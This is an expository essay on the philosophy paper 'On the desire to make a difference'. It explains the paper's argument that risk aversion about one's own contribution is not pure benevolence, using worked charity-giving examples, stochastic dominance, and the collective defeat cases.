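# The argument of "On the desire to make a difference" by Greaves, Thomas, Mogensen and MacAskill

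## Wanting to make a difference and wanting the world to be better

*On the desire to make a difference* (2022) is a paper in moral philosophy and decision theory by Hilary Greaves, William MacAskill, Andreas Mogensen and Teruji Thomas. It is about people who try to do good without knowing what their efforts will achieve. Many of them dislike the risk that their own money or work will make no difference, and they choose charities partly to avoid it. The four philosophers argue that this dislike does not come from pure benevolence. Someone who cared only about how good the world turns out to be would not mind that particular risk, and would sometimes choose differently.

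The Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at the University of Oxford, published the paper as working paper 16-2022 in September 2022. The journal version, Greaves et al. (2024), appeared in *Philosophical Studies* 181(6), pages 1599–1626, in June 2024 with the same abstract.

"On the desire to make a difference" concludes only that some ways of caring about one's own contribution are not benevolence. It leaves open whether caring about one's own contribution is wrong, and its argument does not assume consequentialism, the view that only results matter morally. The conclusion matters in practice because the people who care in those ways mostly believe they are acting benevolently.

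Greaves and colleagues define benevolence as a concern to promote the good. A purely benevolent agent prefers A to B exactly when, and because, A is better than B. An agent with difference-making preferences instead prefers A to B when, and because, she makes a bigger difference to goodness by choosing A. Writing about charity often uses the language of difference-making. In his 2015 book on effective altruism, the movement that tries to do good as efficiently as possible, MacAskill described it as "trying to make the most difference you can". Greaves and colleagues read such phrases charitably, noting that if the two kinds of preference always ranked options the same way, asking how to make the most difference would just be a convenient way to focus on what one controls.

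The two are different in kind even where they agree. Suppose a clinic needs one more grant to open, and either of two donors could pay it. Benevolence gives both donors the same wish, that the clinic open. Difference-making preferences give them rival wishes, since I want that I do more good and you want that you do. Philosophers call a preference of this sort agent-relative: its content changes with the person who holds it. (Benevolence might also allow extra weight for one's own family, but the examples in the paper concern strangers or common friends, so that complication drops out.)

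### Direct impact and the outcome comparison

"Making a difference" has at least two meanings, and the paper quickly dismisses one. Abdullah and Jacinta are passing a pond where a child is drowning, and only one of them can attempt the rescue. Abdullah would do it better, but Jacinta wants to be the one who does good, so she jumps in before he can.

Jacinta wants direct causal impact, meaning that she wants to rescue the child herself. If, for illustration, Abdullah would succeed with probability 0.95 and Jacinta with probability 0.80, her jumping in lowers the child's chance of living by 0.15. Nobody would call that preference benevolent. Greaves and colleagues also think it morally inappropriate, although their main argument does not depend on that judgement.

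In a talk also called *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves supposes instead that the two rescuers are equally good, so the child has no reason to care who jumps. In a more ordinary case from the same talk, an animal lover could work in a shelter, or take a job in a bank and donate half the salary, which would pay for three shelter workers. The bank job puts the animal lover further from the animals but, in at least some versions of the case, helps them more.

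The other meaning is the outcome-comparison difference, which is how much better the outcome is if an agent acts than if she does nothing. On this measure Jacinta should hold back, as benevolence also recommends, whichever option counts as doing nothing. If holding back counts as doing nothing, it scores 0 and jumping in scores −0.15. If jumping in counts as doing nothing, it scores 0 and holding back scores +0.15.

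This measure needs a baseline, a "do nothing" option against which to measure the difference made. In the talk, Greaves suggests that for a donor this means something like leaving the money in the bank or spending it on very expensive coffee. Whether "doing nothing" refers to a definite option is disputable, but Greaves and colleagues grant such a baseline for the sake of argument.

Even the outcome comparison can lead someone to hope for a worse disaster. Jon hears of a landslide in a neighbouring town and can join the rescue with almost no sacrifice. If the landslide is severe, his help saves 6 people and 14 still die. If it is mild, his help saves 2 people and 1 still dies. If Jon always prefers worlds in which he makes a bigger difference, he must hope for the severe landslide, because he would save 4 more people, even though 13 more would die.

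Greaves and colleagues compare this case with a prudential one, in which Jon has a disease. The severe form would take 20 years off his life, and therapy could win back 6 of them. The mild form would take off 3 years, and therapy could win back 2. It would be crazy for Jon to hope for the severe form so that he could save more years.

However, Jon's wish cannot lead him to do anything bad. He helps in either landslide, as he should. He also would not cause a severe landslide if he could, because its severity would then count as part of his own impact. If 20 people would die without Jon's intervention, and he could make the landslide mild before helping, only 1 would die and his difference would be 19 lives instead of 6. So the case shows something odd in Jon's attitude to the world, but not in his choices. Greaves and colleagues do not rest their argument on this case. They allow that a benevolent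 person could perhaps have difference-making preferences within each choice but not between different situations.

### Risk in what one does and risk in how things go

Uncertainty is what lets the preference affect choices. Write G(A, s) for the goodness of the outcome when the agent takes option A and the uncertain facts turn out as in state s. Write G(0, s) for background value, the goodness that the world would contain if she did nothing. Her outcome-comparison difference is then

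D(A, s) = G(A, s) − G(0, s).

Without uncertainty, G(0) is a single number, and subtracting it from the value of every option does not change their order. With uncertainty, G(0) varies from state to state, but its expected value is still the same for every option. The expected difference of A is the expected goodness of A minus this expected background value, so someone who maximises expected difference chooses exactly as someone who maximises expected goodness. Greaves and colleagues say that this person escapes their main criticism and at most shares the oddity of Jon's wishes.

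Wanting to make a difference and wanting the world to be better can conflict when the agent is averse to risk. A mean-preserving spread of a gamble moves probability from the middle towards the extremes without changing the average. For instance, a sure $100 becomes an even chance of $50 or $150. A risk-averse agent prefers a gamble to any mean-preserving spread of it. An agent can be risk-averse about different things. Outcome risk aversion (the paper calls it "axiological risk aversion") is aversion to risk in how good the world is overall, while difference-making risk aversion is aversion to risk in how much good one does oneself.

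One standard way to model risk aversion is to transform the relevant quantity with a function u that rises ever more slowly, such as the square root, and then maximise the average of u. Outcome risk aversion averages u(G(A, s)), while difference-making risk aversion averages u(G(A, s) − G(0, s)). Because the second formula subtracts G(0, s) before applying u, averaging no longer removes the background. The agent's choice can therefore depend on how her contribution varies with everything else that might happen, in ways that don't reflect how good the result is.

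### Two donors

Mustafa has $1000 to give. He is considering the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bednets, and the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative, which treats children for parasitic worms. He thinks the first is slightly more cost-effective on average, but he also thinks each has a 50% chance of doing no net good in the long run.

The paper gives no amounts, so the ones here are illustrative. Giving the full $1000 to charity 1 does 100 units of good if that charity works, and giving it to charity 2 does 96 units if that one works. Giving half the money does half as much good. The charities succeed or fail independently, so the four cases below are equally likely.

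| Gift | Both work | Only 1 works | Only 2 works | Neither works | Average | Average square root |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All to charity 1 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 5.00 |
| All to charity 2 | 96 | 0 | 96 | 0 | 48 | 4.90 |
| Half to each | 98 | 50 | 48 | 0 | 49 | 5.97 |

Splitting the gift does one unit less good on average, but it cuts the chance of having done nothing from 50% to 25%. A donor who values the good he does by its square root will prefer to split. He values giving everything to charity 1 as much as a certain 25 units of good, and splitting as much as a certain 35.7.

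Now suppose he applies the same square root to the goodness of the world, which holds 10,000 units whatever he does. Giving everything to charity 1 yields an average square root of about 100.249, against about 100.245 for the split, so he gives it all to charity 1. His gift is so small beside the total that the curve is nearly straight over the range he can affect. He wanted to split his gift earlier because he was measuring risk in his own contribution.

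Evie also has $1000 to give and is choosing between causes. She accepts that work to prevent human extinction does the most good on average. But she knows that her $1000 would almost certainly change nothing there, because the chance that it decides whether humanity survives is perhaps one in a trillion trillion. Giving it to a global health charity would very probably do a modest amount of good. In the talk, Greaves uses funding for AI safety as her example of the low-probability option.

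Expected value favours the long shot because the possible gain is so large. Nick Bostrom has estimated that future civilisation might support the equivalent of 10<sup>52</sup> human lives, a figure that Tarsney quotes in *Exceeding Expectations* (2018). A 10<sup>−24</sup> chance of gaining that many lives is worth 10<sup>28</sup> lives in expectation. Mild risk aversion does not reverse the ranking. If u is the square root and the health gift would save one life for certain, the health gift scores 1 and the long shot scores 10<sup>−24</sup> × 10<sup>26</sup>, or 100. A donor whose u flattens out faster, like a logarithm, will choose the health charity by a wide margin. So Evie's reluctance requires risk aversion that is both strong and directed at her own contribution.

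Outcome risk aversion would not necessarily give her the same excuse. Greaves and colleagues say that its effect can generally go either way. One might expect an agent who fears bad outcomes to have extra reason to insure against extinction, since it is among the worst things that could happen. But survival carries risks too, because a long future might go badly. For the details they cite a manuscript by Greaves, MacAskill and Mogensen, *Risk aversion, ambiguity aversion and longtermism*, which their reference list gives as unpublished. It still seemed to be unpublished in June 2026, when Mogensen's list of works on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, had no entry for it.

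The same question about the target arises if Evie says that she ignores tiny probabilities. The probability that *she* makes the difference is tiny, but the probability of extinction need not be.

Greaves and colleagues base both cases on what they call anecdotal evidence that many donors prefer to diversify, and prefer funding health to funding extinction-risk work, even when they accept that the alternative has higher expected value. They do not rely on a survey. The philosophical argument does not depend on how common these preferences are, though its practical interest does.

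Snowden (2019), in *Should we give to more than one charity?*, rejects both kinds of risk aversion in choices that affect other people's welfare, and holds that in simple cases a donor should give to one charity. Greaves and colleagues need only a much weaker claim, because they can accept that a benevolent person may be averse to risk in how the world goes, and object only to risk aversion about the difference that person makes.

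### Buchak on dividing gifts

The philosopher Lara Buchak has made the most developed case that aversion to risk can favour dividing one's gifts. In *How should risk and ambiguity affect our charitable giving?* (2023), she imagines a donor with $200 to give to two charities, A and B. Each $100 does 2 units of good if the receiving charity's approach is effective and 1 unit if it isn't. Suppose each approach independently has a one-half chance of being effective. Giving everything to one charity then produces either 2 or 4 units, with equal probability. Splitting the money produces 3 units with probability one half, and 2 or 4 units with probability one quarter each. Both options produce 3 units on average, but the outcomes of splitting are less spread out.

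Buchak's theory of risk changes the weight that each improvement gets, while leaving the value of outcomes unchanged. The agent starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds each further gain, multiplied by a function of the probability of getting at least that much. If the function squares probabilities, the undivided gift scores 2 + 2 × 0.25 = 2.5, and the split scores 2 + 0.5625 + 0.0625 = 2.625. The risk-avoidant donor splits the gift, and would still do so if charity B were slightly worse.

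All this assumes a "flat" status quo, meaning that the background value is known. Under that assumption the goodness of the world is a constant plus the difference the donor makes, so any spread in one is an equal spread in the other. Between gifts with the same average, the two kinds of risk aversion agree. On Buchak's theory they agree about every gift, because adding a constant to all the outcomes raises every score by that constant. (The square-root model parted them in Mustafa's case only because splitting cost him a unit on average, and in that model aversion fades as the total grows.)

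Buchak then drops the assumption, and the case for dividing gifts becomes conditional, because one of the charities may work as insurance. Suppose the world is 3 units worse off exactly when charity A is most effective. For example, A's vitamins might treat a disease that may or may not be present, while B's improve the lives of people who are already healthy. The results below use the same even and independent odds as before and are measured from the status quo without the disease.

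| Gift | Goodness of the world, in four equally likely cases | Difference made, in the same cases |
|---|---|---|
| $200 to A | 1, 1, 2, 2 | 4, 4, 2, 2 |
| $200 to B | 1, −1, 4, 2 | 4, 2, 4, 2 |
| $100 to each | 1, 0, 3, 2 | 4, 3, 3, 2 |

In every row, the value of the world averages 1.5 and the difference made averages 3. A donor averse to risk in outcomes gives everything to A, because the value of the world then varies least. A donor averse to risk in the difference made still splits the donation, because 2, 3, 3, 4 is less spread out than 2, 2, 4, 4. The two donors therefore give differently here, although they gave the same way when the status quo was the same in every state.

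Other people's giving can have a similar effect. If everyone else's donations to A exceed their donations to B by at least $200, the risk-avoidant donor should give the whole $200 to B to hedge the donors' combined giving. Background uncertainty can also be much larger than the effect of the donor's contribution. Drawing on Tarsney's work, Buchak notes that if the probability distribution over the status quo's value is spread out enough and has large enough tails, giving everything to the charity with the higher average value is at least as likely as splitting to reach any given level of goodness, and more likely to reach some levels. Even a risk-avoidant donor should then give everything to that charity.

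Some of the case for diversifying survives. Buchak holds that diversifying is still right wherever dividing the money is the best hedge. She thinks this is more often true for a donor who cares about a single cause or place, where there is less background uncertainty, and for all donors acting together, whose combined money is large enough to outweigh that uncertainty. A small donor who cares about the whole world has less reason to diversify.

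Buchak also allows that some people care specifically about the good their own money does. On this account, making the most difference "by definition assumes a flat status quo", because making no difference always counts as zero, however well or badly the world is going. Buchak suggests that this may explain why people divide even small gifts, and may also give them a reason to do so. Greaves and colleagues would accept much of the explanation, but they deny that the reason can be pure benevolence, because counting from that zero leaves out real variation in how well things go for everyone else.

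## One agent: the stochastic dominance argument

To show that difference-making risk aversion is not benevolent, Greaves and colleagues need a test that every benevolent preference must pass. When there is no uncertainty, a benevolent agent never prefers A to B if B leads to the better outcome. Under uncertainty, A may turn out better in one state and B in another, and people disagree about how to weigh the two. So the paper uses tests weak enough that people with quite different attitudes to risk can accept them.

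### Two kinds of dominance

The weaker test is statewise dominance. Writing G(A, s) for goodness as before, option B statewise dominates option A if

G(B, s) ≥ G(A, s) in every state s, and G(B, s) > G(A, s) in some state with positive probability.

In words, B is at least as good as A however the uncertainty resolves, and it might be better. An agent with difference-making risk aversion will still pick B, provided they would rather do more good than less. In each state they subtract the same background value from both options, so the difference B makes is also at least as large as the difference A makes.

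Stochastic dominance compares chances instead of states. B stochastically dominates A if

P(G(B) ≥ g) ≥ P(G(A) ≥ g) for every level of goodness g, with a strict inequality for some g.

B is at least as likely as A to reach any given level, and more likely to reach at least one. Tarsney's *Exceeding Expectations* defends stochastic dominance as a general principle of choice and illustrates it with two tickets on a fair coin. One pays $1 on heads and the other pays $2 on tails. The tails ticket does not statewise dominate the heads ticket, because it pays nothing on heads. But both tickets give a one-half chance of at least $1, and only the tails ticket gives any chance of $2, so it stochastically dominates the heads ticket.

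Hardly anyone in decision theory rejects the principle. Buchak's theory of risk satisfies it, and Tarsney knows of no widely discussed theory of rational choice that doesn't. The original version of prospect theory, a psychological account of how people actually choose, allowed violations, and a version that doesn't allow them replaced it largely for that reason.

### Swap and sweeten

The two tests give different results in an example that Greaves and colleagues call "Swap and sweeten". An agent must choose before someone flips a fair coin. In the example, x is a small positive number.

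| Option | Goodness, heads | Goodness, tails | Difference made, heads | Difference made, tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 20 + x | 0 | 20 + x |
| C | 10 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

In the goodness columns, B statewise dominates C, because the two are equal on heads and B is better on tails. C is A with the heads and tails outcomes swapped. Each gives a one-half chance of 10 and a one-half chance of 20, so they are equivalent as far as the goodness of the world is concerned. A benevolent agent should therefore prefer B to C, be indifferent between C and A, and so prefer B to A.

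One can also compare A and B directly. Both are certain to reach 10, and both have a one-half chance of reaching 20. Only B has any chance of reaching 20 + x, so B stochastically dominates A.

In the last two columns, however, A makes a difference of 10 for certain, while B makes either none or a large one. If x were zero, B's differences would be 0 or 20, which is a mean-preserving spread of a sure 10, so every difference-making risk-averse agent would strictly prefer A. If such an agent's preferences are also continuous, so that a tiny change in goodness can't reverse a strict preference, she still prefers A for some positive x.

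The largest x at which she still prefers A depends on how risk-averse she is. If she values the difference she makes by its square root, A scores √10 and B scores ½√(20 + x). She then prefers A when 40 > 20 + x, that is, when x is below 20. At x = 19 she chooses A, even though the world's expected value is 15 under A and 24.5 under B.

The working paper puts the limit for this agent at 2.5, which is too low for its own table. The number may be left over from the version of the example in Greaves's talk, where B adds x on heads as well. In that version, the agent prefers A when 2√10 > √x + √(20 + x), which holds when x is below 2.5.

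A more risk-averse agent may prefer A however much good B would do on tails. If she values a difference d at 1 − e<sup>−d/10</sup>, for example, A scores 0.63 and B can never score more than 0.5.

Risk aversion about outcomes never has this effect. If u is any increasing function of the goodness of the world, the expected value of u is ½u(20) + ½u(10) for A and ½u(10) + ½u(20 + x) for B. B's is higher for every positive x, however concave u is.

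Laid out in steps, the argument is short:

1. A difference-making risk-averse agent (with continuous preferences) sometimes prefers one option to another that stochastically dominates it in goodness.
2. A purely benevolent agent never does.
3. So difference-making risk aversion is not purely benevolent.

Swap and sweeten proves the first premise. In the talk, Greaves says of the second, "I thump the table and insist", though she adds that this premise is harder to resist than the corresponding one in her argument about groups.

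### Does it matter which face of the coin pays?

The second premise can be defended with a point from Tarsney. If one option stochastically dominates another, you can always get statewise dominance by dividing the possibilities into equally likely states and rearranging which outcome goes with which state. Swapping heads and tails does this for A and B. So anyone who accepts statewise dominance, and who thinks that only the chances of good and bad outcomes matter, must also accept stochastic dominance.

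A person who cares about differences state by state can reject the second of those assumptions. She never chooses an option that is sure to leave the world no better and might leave it worse. If she takes A and the coin lands heads, the world is at 20, whereas B would have left it at 10. She may say that she need only worry about doing worse in the same circumstances, and that comparing A's outcome on heads with B's outcome on tails is irrelevant.

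Greaves and colleagues answer that the pairing of coin faces with outcomes makes no difference to how good the world is, because neither face is better in itself. The agent has to strictly prefer A to C although both offer the same chances of the same goodness, so nothing about the world's prospects can explain that preference.

The row for doing nothing explains it. Suppose that doing nothing would leave the world at 0 on heads and 10 on tails, instead of the other way round, while A and B lead to the same outcomes as before. A now makes a difference of 20 or 0, and B makes a difference of 10 or 10 + x. The same agent now prefers B, because of a change in an option that she was never going to take.

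She could still insist that 20 units on heads are worth more than 20 units on tails. Tarsney holds that if the state in which an outcome occurs matters, the outcome's value should already include it. The numbers in the table would then change, and B might no longer dominate. But she would need a reason to think the world itself is better when its goodness comes on heads, and the only candidate is that she would have contributed more of that goodness on heads.

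Her preferences also respect stochastic dominance over differences made. If one option has better chances of contributing at least any given amount, she takes it. Here neither does, since A is more likely to contribute at least 10 and B is more likely to contribute at least 20. Greaves and colleagues grant this and say that it does not undermine their point, which is about goodness. I think they are right, but it limits the kind of fault they have found. Tarsney's principle applies to whatever the agent has most reason to pursue. If someone had good reason to pursue her own contribution, Swap and sweeten would not show that she was irrational, only that her reason was not benevolence.

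### When the background and the payoff are linked

In Swap and sweeten, B does good only on tails, which is also where the world would otherwise be worse. To see how much this matters, suppose background value is h on heads and t on tails, and A and B make the same differences as before. A then leads to h + 10 on heads and t + 10 on tails, while B leads to h on heads and t + 20 + x on tails.

With two equally likely outcomes each, B dominates A if B's worse outcome is at least as good as A's worse outcome, and B's better outcome at least as good as A's better one, with a strict improvement somewhere. If h is no greater than t, B fails, because it can leave the world at h while A guarantees at least h + 10. If h is greater than t, A's outcomes are t + 10 at worst and h + 10 at best. B matches the worse one only if h ≥ t + 10, and it matches the better one only if t + 20 + x ≥ h + 10. So B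 dominates A exactly when

10 ≤ h − t ≤ 10 + x.

In the example, the gap is 10, the lowest value that gives dominance. With x = 1, a gap of 9 or 12 would remove the dominance. B has to work as insurance, like the vitamins in Buchak's example, and the amount insured has to be nearly right.

Someone who is averse to risk in her own contribution could find this reassuring. Bednets do not happen to work best exactly when the rest of the world is worse off by about the value of one donation. If the background is known, or if it has a floor and is independent of what the charities achieve, no option can dominate another that has a better worst case, because only the second is certain to leave the world above the floor by at least its worst-case amount. On this view, Mustafa's split gift and Evie's health donation probably escape the objection, and the risk-averse donor can keep using her rule while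 watching for the rare exceptions.

### When the background is independent but very uncertain

However, the total value of the world has no obvious lower bound, and the safeguard fails without one. Tarsney compares doing nothing with a gamble that saves two lives with probability one half and otherwise causes one death. If background value is known, neither option dominates, because doing nothing is more likely to avoid a loss and the gamble is more likely to produce a gain.

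Now let background value be uncertain and independent of the gamble, and pick any level of goodness g. The gamble lifts the world to g if it succeeds and the background is less than two lives short. It drops the world below g if it fails and the background is less than one life above. So it raises the chance of reaching g if

½ P(g − 2 ≤ background < g) > ½ P(g ≤ background < g + 1).

The interval on the left is twice as wide, so if the probability density of the background never changes by more than a factor of two within any range of three lives, the left side is larger at every g. The gamble then stochastically dominates doing nothing.

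Tarsney's general theorem has the same form. It uses a graph showing, for each possible payoff, one option's chance of yielding at least that much minus the other's. The area above zero divided by the area below it gives a ratio, which is 2 for the gamble. The option with the higher expected value dominates if this ratio exceeds the largest factor by which the background density varies across the range of payoffs. Stretching the background brings that factor down towards 1, so any option with a higher expected value eventually dominates.

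This needs a background whose tails do not thin out too fast. A normal distribution does not work, because far enough into its lower tail the density changes by more than any given factor within three lives. A Laplace distribution, whose density falls by the same proportion with each further unit from its peak, has tails that are just heavy enough. With a Laplace background, the gamble dominates doing nothing once the central 95% of the distribution extends more than about 6.2 lives in each direction.

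Tarsney uses a Laplace background with a 95% interval of plus or minus 500 lives, and calls even that implausibly narrow for someone who cares about the whole world. The table below varies p, the probability of success, and keeps the chance of causing one death at one half. It also gives results for a Cauchy background, which has the same 95% interval but much heavier tails.

| Lives saved on success | Higher expected value if p exceeds | Dominates, Laplace background, if p exceeds | Dominates, Cauchy background, if p exceeds |
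|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.2523 | 0.2597 |
| 2000 | 0.00025 | 0.0030 | 0.0095 |

For the modest gamble, dominance demands almost exactly what expected value demands.

Background uncertainty does not affect the choice of an agent who considers only the difference she makes. Suppose she uses Buchak's rule with squared probabilities. The even gamble scores −1 + 3 × 0.25 = −0.25 and doing nothing scores 0, so she declines the gamble. If she applied the same rule to the goodness of the world, she would have to accept the gamble once it stochastically dominated doing nothing, because the rule respects stochastic dominance. Her refusal therefore conflicts with benevolence, even though her options have no special link to the rest of the world.

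The same applies to Mustafa. With the illustrative amounts used earlier, giving everything to the better charity dominates splitting the gift if his uncertainty about the background follows a Laplace distribution with a 95% interval of about 2000 units either way, which is only 20 times the most his gift could achieve.

*Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise* (2018) found the same phenomenon independently and works out examples in money. In one, a bet pays $12 or loses $10 with equal probability, for an average gain of $1. A background risk with a standard deviation of $3,525 can make taking this bet stochastically dominate refusing it. For a bet that pays $100 or loses $50, a standard deviation of $4,551 is enough. The paper compares risks of this size to those of unemployment or changing house prices. The shape of the background risk also matters. In the first example, it is 99%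 a normal distribution with a standard deviation of $3,500, and the remaining 1% must have heavier tails.

Tarsney argues that a donor's uncertainty about the world should have such tails. With thinner tails, she would have to be vastly more confident that the universe contains some enormous quantity of value than that it contains one unit more, and the ratio between the two levels of confidence would grow without limit as the quantity grew. She has no evidence for anything so precise. And if she gives even a little credence to a heavy-tailed distribution, her overall distribution will have heavy tails too. One likely source of them is uncertainty about the number of galaxies, since nobody knows an upper limit on the size of the universe. Tarsney mostly leaves aside the harder case of an infinite universe.

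The second premise is less obvious here than in Swap and sweeten. If the agent learned the background value, whatever it was, neither option would dominate, and she could decline the gamble without violating the principle. It is strange that she should be obliged to take the gamble because she doesn't know something unrelated to it. Still, as long as she doesn't know the background value, declining makes the world less likely to reach any given level of goodness, and it is hard to see why a benevolent person would choose that.

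### Very small probabilities

Dominance has less force when an option's expected value comes from a tiny chance of an enormous payoff. Compare saving one life for certain with a probability p of saving some astronomical number. The sure option lifts the world to level g whenever the background is less than one life short. The long shot cannot raise the chance of reaching g by more than p, however large its payoff. So the long shot can dominate only if

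p > (1 − p) × the probability of the likeliest one-life interval of background value.

If the background is spread over about a billion lives, the threshold is roughly one in a billion. Raising the payoff to Bostrom's 10<sup>52</sup> lives or more does not lower the threshold.

Evie's chance of one in a trillion trillion is far below that, so with this much background uncertainty she can prefer the health charity without violating stochastic dominance. Dominance could require the long shot only if her uncertainty spread over something like 10<sup>24</sup> lives. Tarsney regards a billion as conservative and thinks the right figure is much larger, so whether Evie may prefer the health charity depends on how uncertain she should be about the total value there is.

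Some people would give up stochastic dominance and keep only statewise dominance rather than accept bets with one chance in a billion. Tarsney replies that the arguments for stochastic dominance are much stronger than anyone's intuitions about such bets. Greaves and colleagues do not need to settle that dispute, because Swap and sweeten contains no probability smaller than one half. A person who distrusts stochastic dominance only when probabilities are tiny still has to explain why she prefers A to B.

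## Several agents: the collective defeat argument

The swap and sweeten argument concerns one person and a coin. Greaves and colleagues also argue that when several people with the same attitude act at once, each can choose well by their own standards, yet together they can leave the world certainly worse than it could have been.

### Rio and Renzo

Rio and Renzo each choose between two altruistic projects, Safe and Risky, and both measure goodness in lives saved. Safe saves 2 lives for certain but also does a small harm, as bad as the loss of x lives. Risky saves either 0 or 4 lives, with equal probability. The two Risky projects are perfectly anticorrelated, so if Rio and Renzo both chose Risky, exactly one of them would succeed.

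Suppose each of them values the difference they make by its square root. Safe then scores √(2 − x) and Risky scores ½√0 + ½√4 = 1, so each prefers Safe whenever x is below 1. The other person's choice doesn't affect this preference, because the effects of the two projects add up. With x = 0.5, the world gains the following amounts.

| | Rio chooses Safe | Rio chooses Risky |
|---|---|---|
| Renzo chooses Safe | 3 | 1.5 or 5.5 |
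| Renzo chooses Risky | 1.5 or 5.5 | 4 |

Both choose Safe, and the world gains 3. If both had chosen Risky, it would have gained 4 whichever way the coin fell, so the option profile (Risky, Risky) statewise dominates (Safe, Safe).

As in Swap and sweeten, anyone with continuous preferences who is averse to risk in the difference they themselves make, not just someone who uses the square root, makes the same choice when x is small enough. In her talk, Greaves gives a version without the harm, in which Risky saves either 0 or 5 lives. Two cautious donors then save 4 people when they could have been certain of saving 5.

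Suppose that Rio and Renzo apply the square root to the world's total gain instead. If Renzo chooses Risky, Rio can also choose Risky, which makes the total a certain 4 and scores 2. If Rio chooses Safe, the total has an even chance of being 1.5 or 5.5, which scores about 1.78. Rio therefore chooses Risky, and Renzo reasons in the same way. Two people who maximise the expected difference they make also choose Risky, because it averages 2 lives, compared with 1.5 for Safe. The loss arises only when people are both risk averse and focused on their own contribution.

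### Three lunch appointments

Well-meaning people often fail to bring about the best result, and nobody concludes that their intentions were less good. Greaves and colleagues use examples about lunch appointments to distinguish these ordinary failures from the case of Rio and Renzo.

Douglas and Gustav want to meet and don't mind whether they eat curry or pizza, but they can't communicate. Douglas goes for curry and Gustav goes for pizza, each because he expects to find the other there. They miss each other because both have false beliefs.

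Malin and Jill both prefer curry to pizza, but they care more about meeting. Each correctly expects the other at the pizza place, perhaps because their department's seminar always goes there, so they meet but eat the meal they like less. A phone call would have solved the problem without a binding promise, because each would want to go to the curry place if she expected the other there.

Thomas and Lél also prefer curry, but they have complicated relationships with the restaurant owners. Thomas thinks that going to the pizza place alone would cause great happiness, but that Lél going there alone would cause great suffering. Lél thinks the reverse. Thomas therefore thinks it better to go for pizza whatever Lél does, either to cause the happiness or to prevent the suffering. Lél reasons the same way, so they eat pizza together, although both would rather have met for curry.

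A Nash equilibrium is an option profile in which each agent, taking the others' choices as given, prefers to play their own part. Greaves and colleagues use this idea to define *strong collective defeat of goodness*. The agents' preferences exhibit it if, in some group decision where everyone has the same probabilities, every Nash equilibrium is statewise dominated in goodness by another option profile.

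None of the lunches meets this definition. Douglas and Gustav are not in an equilibrium, since each would rather have joined the other. Malin and Jill are in an equilibrium, but curry for both is another one, and no outcome dominates it. Thomas and Lél's lunch fails because they disagree about the probabilities. Rio and Renzo's case does meet the definition. Each prefers Safe whatever the other does, so (Safe, Safe) is their only equilibrium, and (Risky, Risky) dominates it.

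The word "every" matters for people who are averse to risk in the total. If they use the square root of the total and x is below about 0.29, (Safe, Safe) is also an equilibrium, because a sure 4 − 2x scores higher than an even chance of 2 − x or 6 − x. They could get stuck there, as Malin and Jill got stuck with pizza. But (Risky, Risky) is an equilibrium too, and they could reach it with a phone call.

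Even if Rio and Renzo could phone each other, they would not agree to both choose Risky. With x = 0.5, each values a sure contribution of 1.5 at 1.22 and an even chance of contributing 0 or 4 at 1. After the coin had landed, whichever of them had saved nobody would still wish that both had chosen Safe.

For this reason Greaves and colleagues distinguish a defeat of goodness from collective self-defeat, in which people acting on their own preferences produce an outcome they all like less. The standard example of collective self-defeat is the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each prisoner gains by confessing whatever the other does, yet both would rather that neither had confessed. Agent-relative preferences often lead to collective self-defeat, and difference-making preferences can do so in other cases. But Rio and Renzo both get what they prefer, and the outcome is worse for the world. The journal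 abstract therefore describes the defeat as "from the point of view of betterness".

### Why a shared aim prevents it

Agents who maximise expected utility cannot suffer strong collective defeat if they share the same probabilities and the same utility function, and that function increases with goodness. Proving this requires finding an equilibrium that no other profile dominates.

1. Since the agents share their utilities and probabilities, they all assign the same expected utility to any given option profile. Let P be a profile for which this number is as high as possible.
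2. Suppose one agent departs from P while the others keep to it. The result is another available profile, so its expected utility is no higher than P's. Nobody prefers to depart, and P is a Nash equilibrium.
3. Suppose some profile Q statewise dominated P. Since utility rises with goodness, Q's expected utility would be higher than P's. That contradicts the choice of P, so nothing dominates it.

The working paper's proof leaves the third step to the reader. It uses expected utility mainly to give the agents a common ranking of profiles that respects statewise dominance. Any other common ranking with that property would be enough, so people who all apply Buchak's rule to the goodness of the world, with the same weighting of probabilities, also avoid collective defeat.

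Rio and Renzo do not share a ranking, even though their preferences have the same form. If both choose Risky and the coin lands heads, Rio counts 4 and Renzo counts 0.

### Does defeat show a lack of benevolence?

The argument itself has two premises:

1. Truly benevolent preferences cannot exhibit strong collective defeat of goodness.
2. Difference-making risk-averse preferences exhibit it.
3. So difference-making risk-averse preferences are not truly benevolent.

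Rio and Renzo establish the second premise. The first is harder to defend, and in her talk Greaves calls it "the thorny one".

One could object that the definition is tailored to the conclusion. It excludes false beliefs, bad coordination and differing probabilities, which are the known ways for benevolent people to end up with a bad result, and according to the premise, benevolent people never end up with one in any other way. Greaves and colleagues reply that these cases are excluded because the preferences are not to blame for them. In each lunch case, something else causes the bad result. Rio and Renzo, however, have no false beliefs, no better equilibrium to coordinate on and no disagreement about the coin, so only their preferences are left to explain the loss.

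This is an argument by elimination, so its strength depends on whether it considers every alternative. A case in the same paper suggests that it misses at least one. Hong and Liu each choose between A and B, and a fair coin then determines how many lives they save between them. The paper uses small unspecified amounts x and y, but here both are 1.

| | Liu chooses A | Liu chooses B |
|---|---|---|
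| Hong chooses A | 50 on heads, 150 on tails | 1 on heads, 201 on tails |
| Hong chooses B | 98 either way | 49 on heads, 149 on tails |

Liu and Hong both care only about the total. Liu is neutral about risk and prefers B whatever Hong does, since B raises the average from 100 to 101 if Hong chooses A and from 98 to 99 if she chooses B. Hong is averse to risk in the total. If she values it by its square root, she also prefers B whatever Liu does. The expected square root is 9.90 with B and 9.66 with A if Liu chooses A, and 9.60 with B and 7.59 with A if Liu chooses B. So both choose B, and one person dies who would certainly have lived if both had chosen A.

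This case meets the definition of strong collective defeat, and neither agent gives special weight to their own contribution. Greaves and colleagues think two responses are reasonable. One is to keep the first premise and conclude that Hong or Liu is not truly benevolent, perhaps because benevolence requires a particular degree of risk aversion, such as zero. The other is to amend the definition to exclude cases where the agents have different attitudes to risk, much as it already excludes cases where they assign different probabilities.

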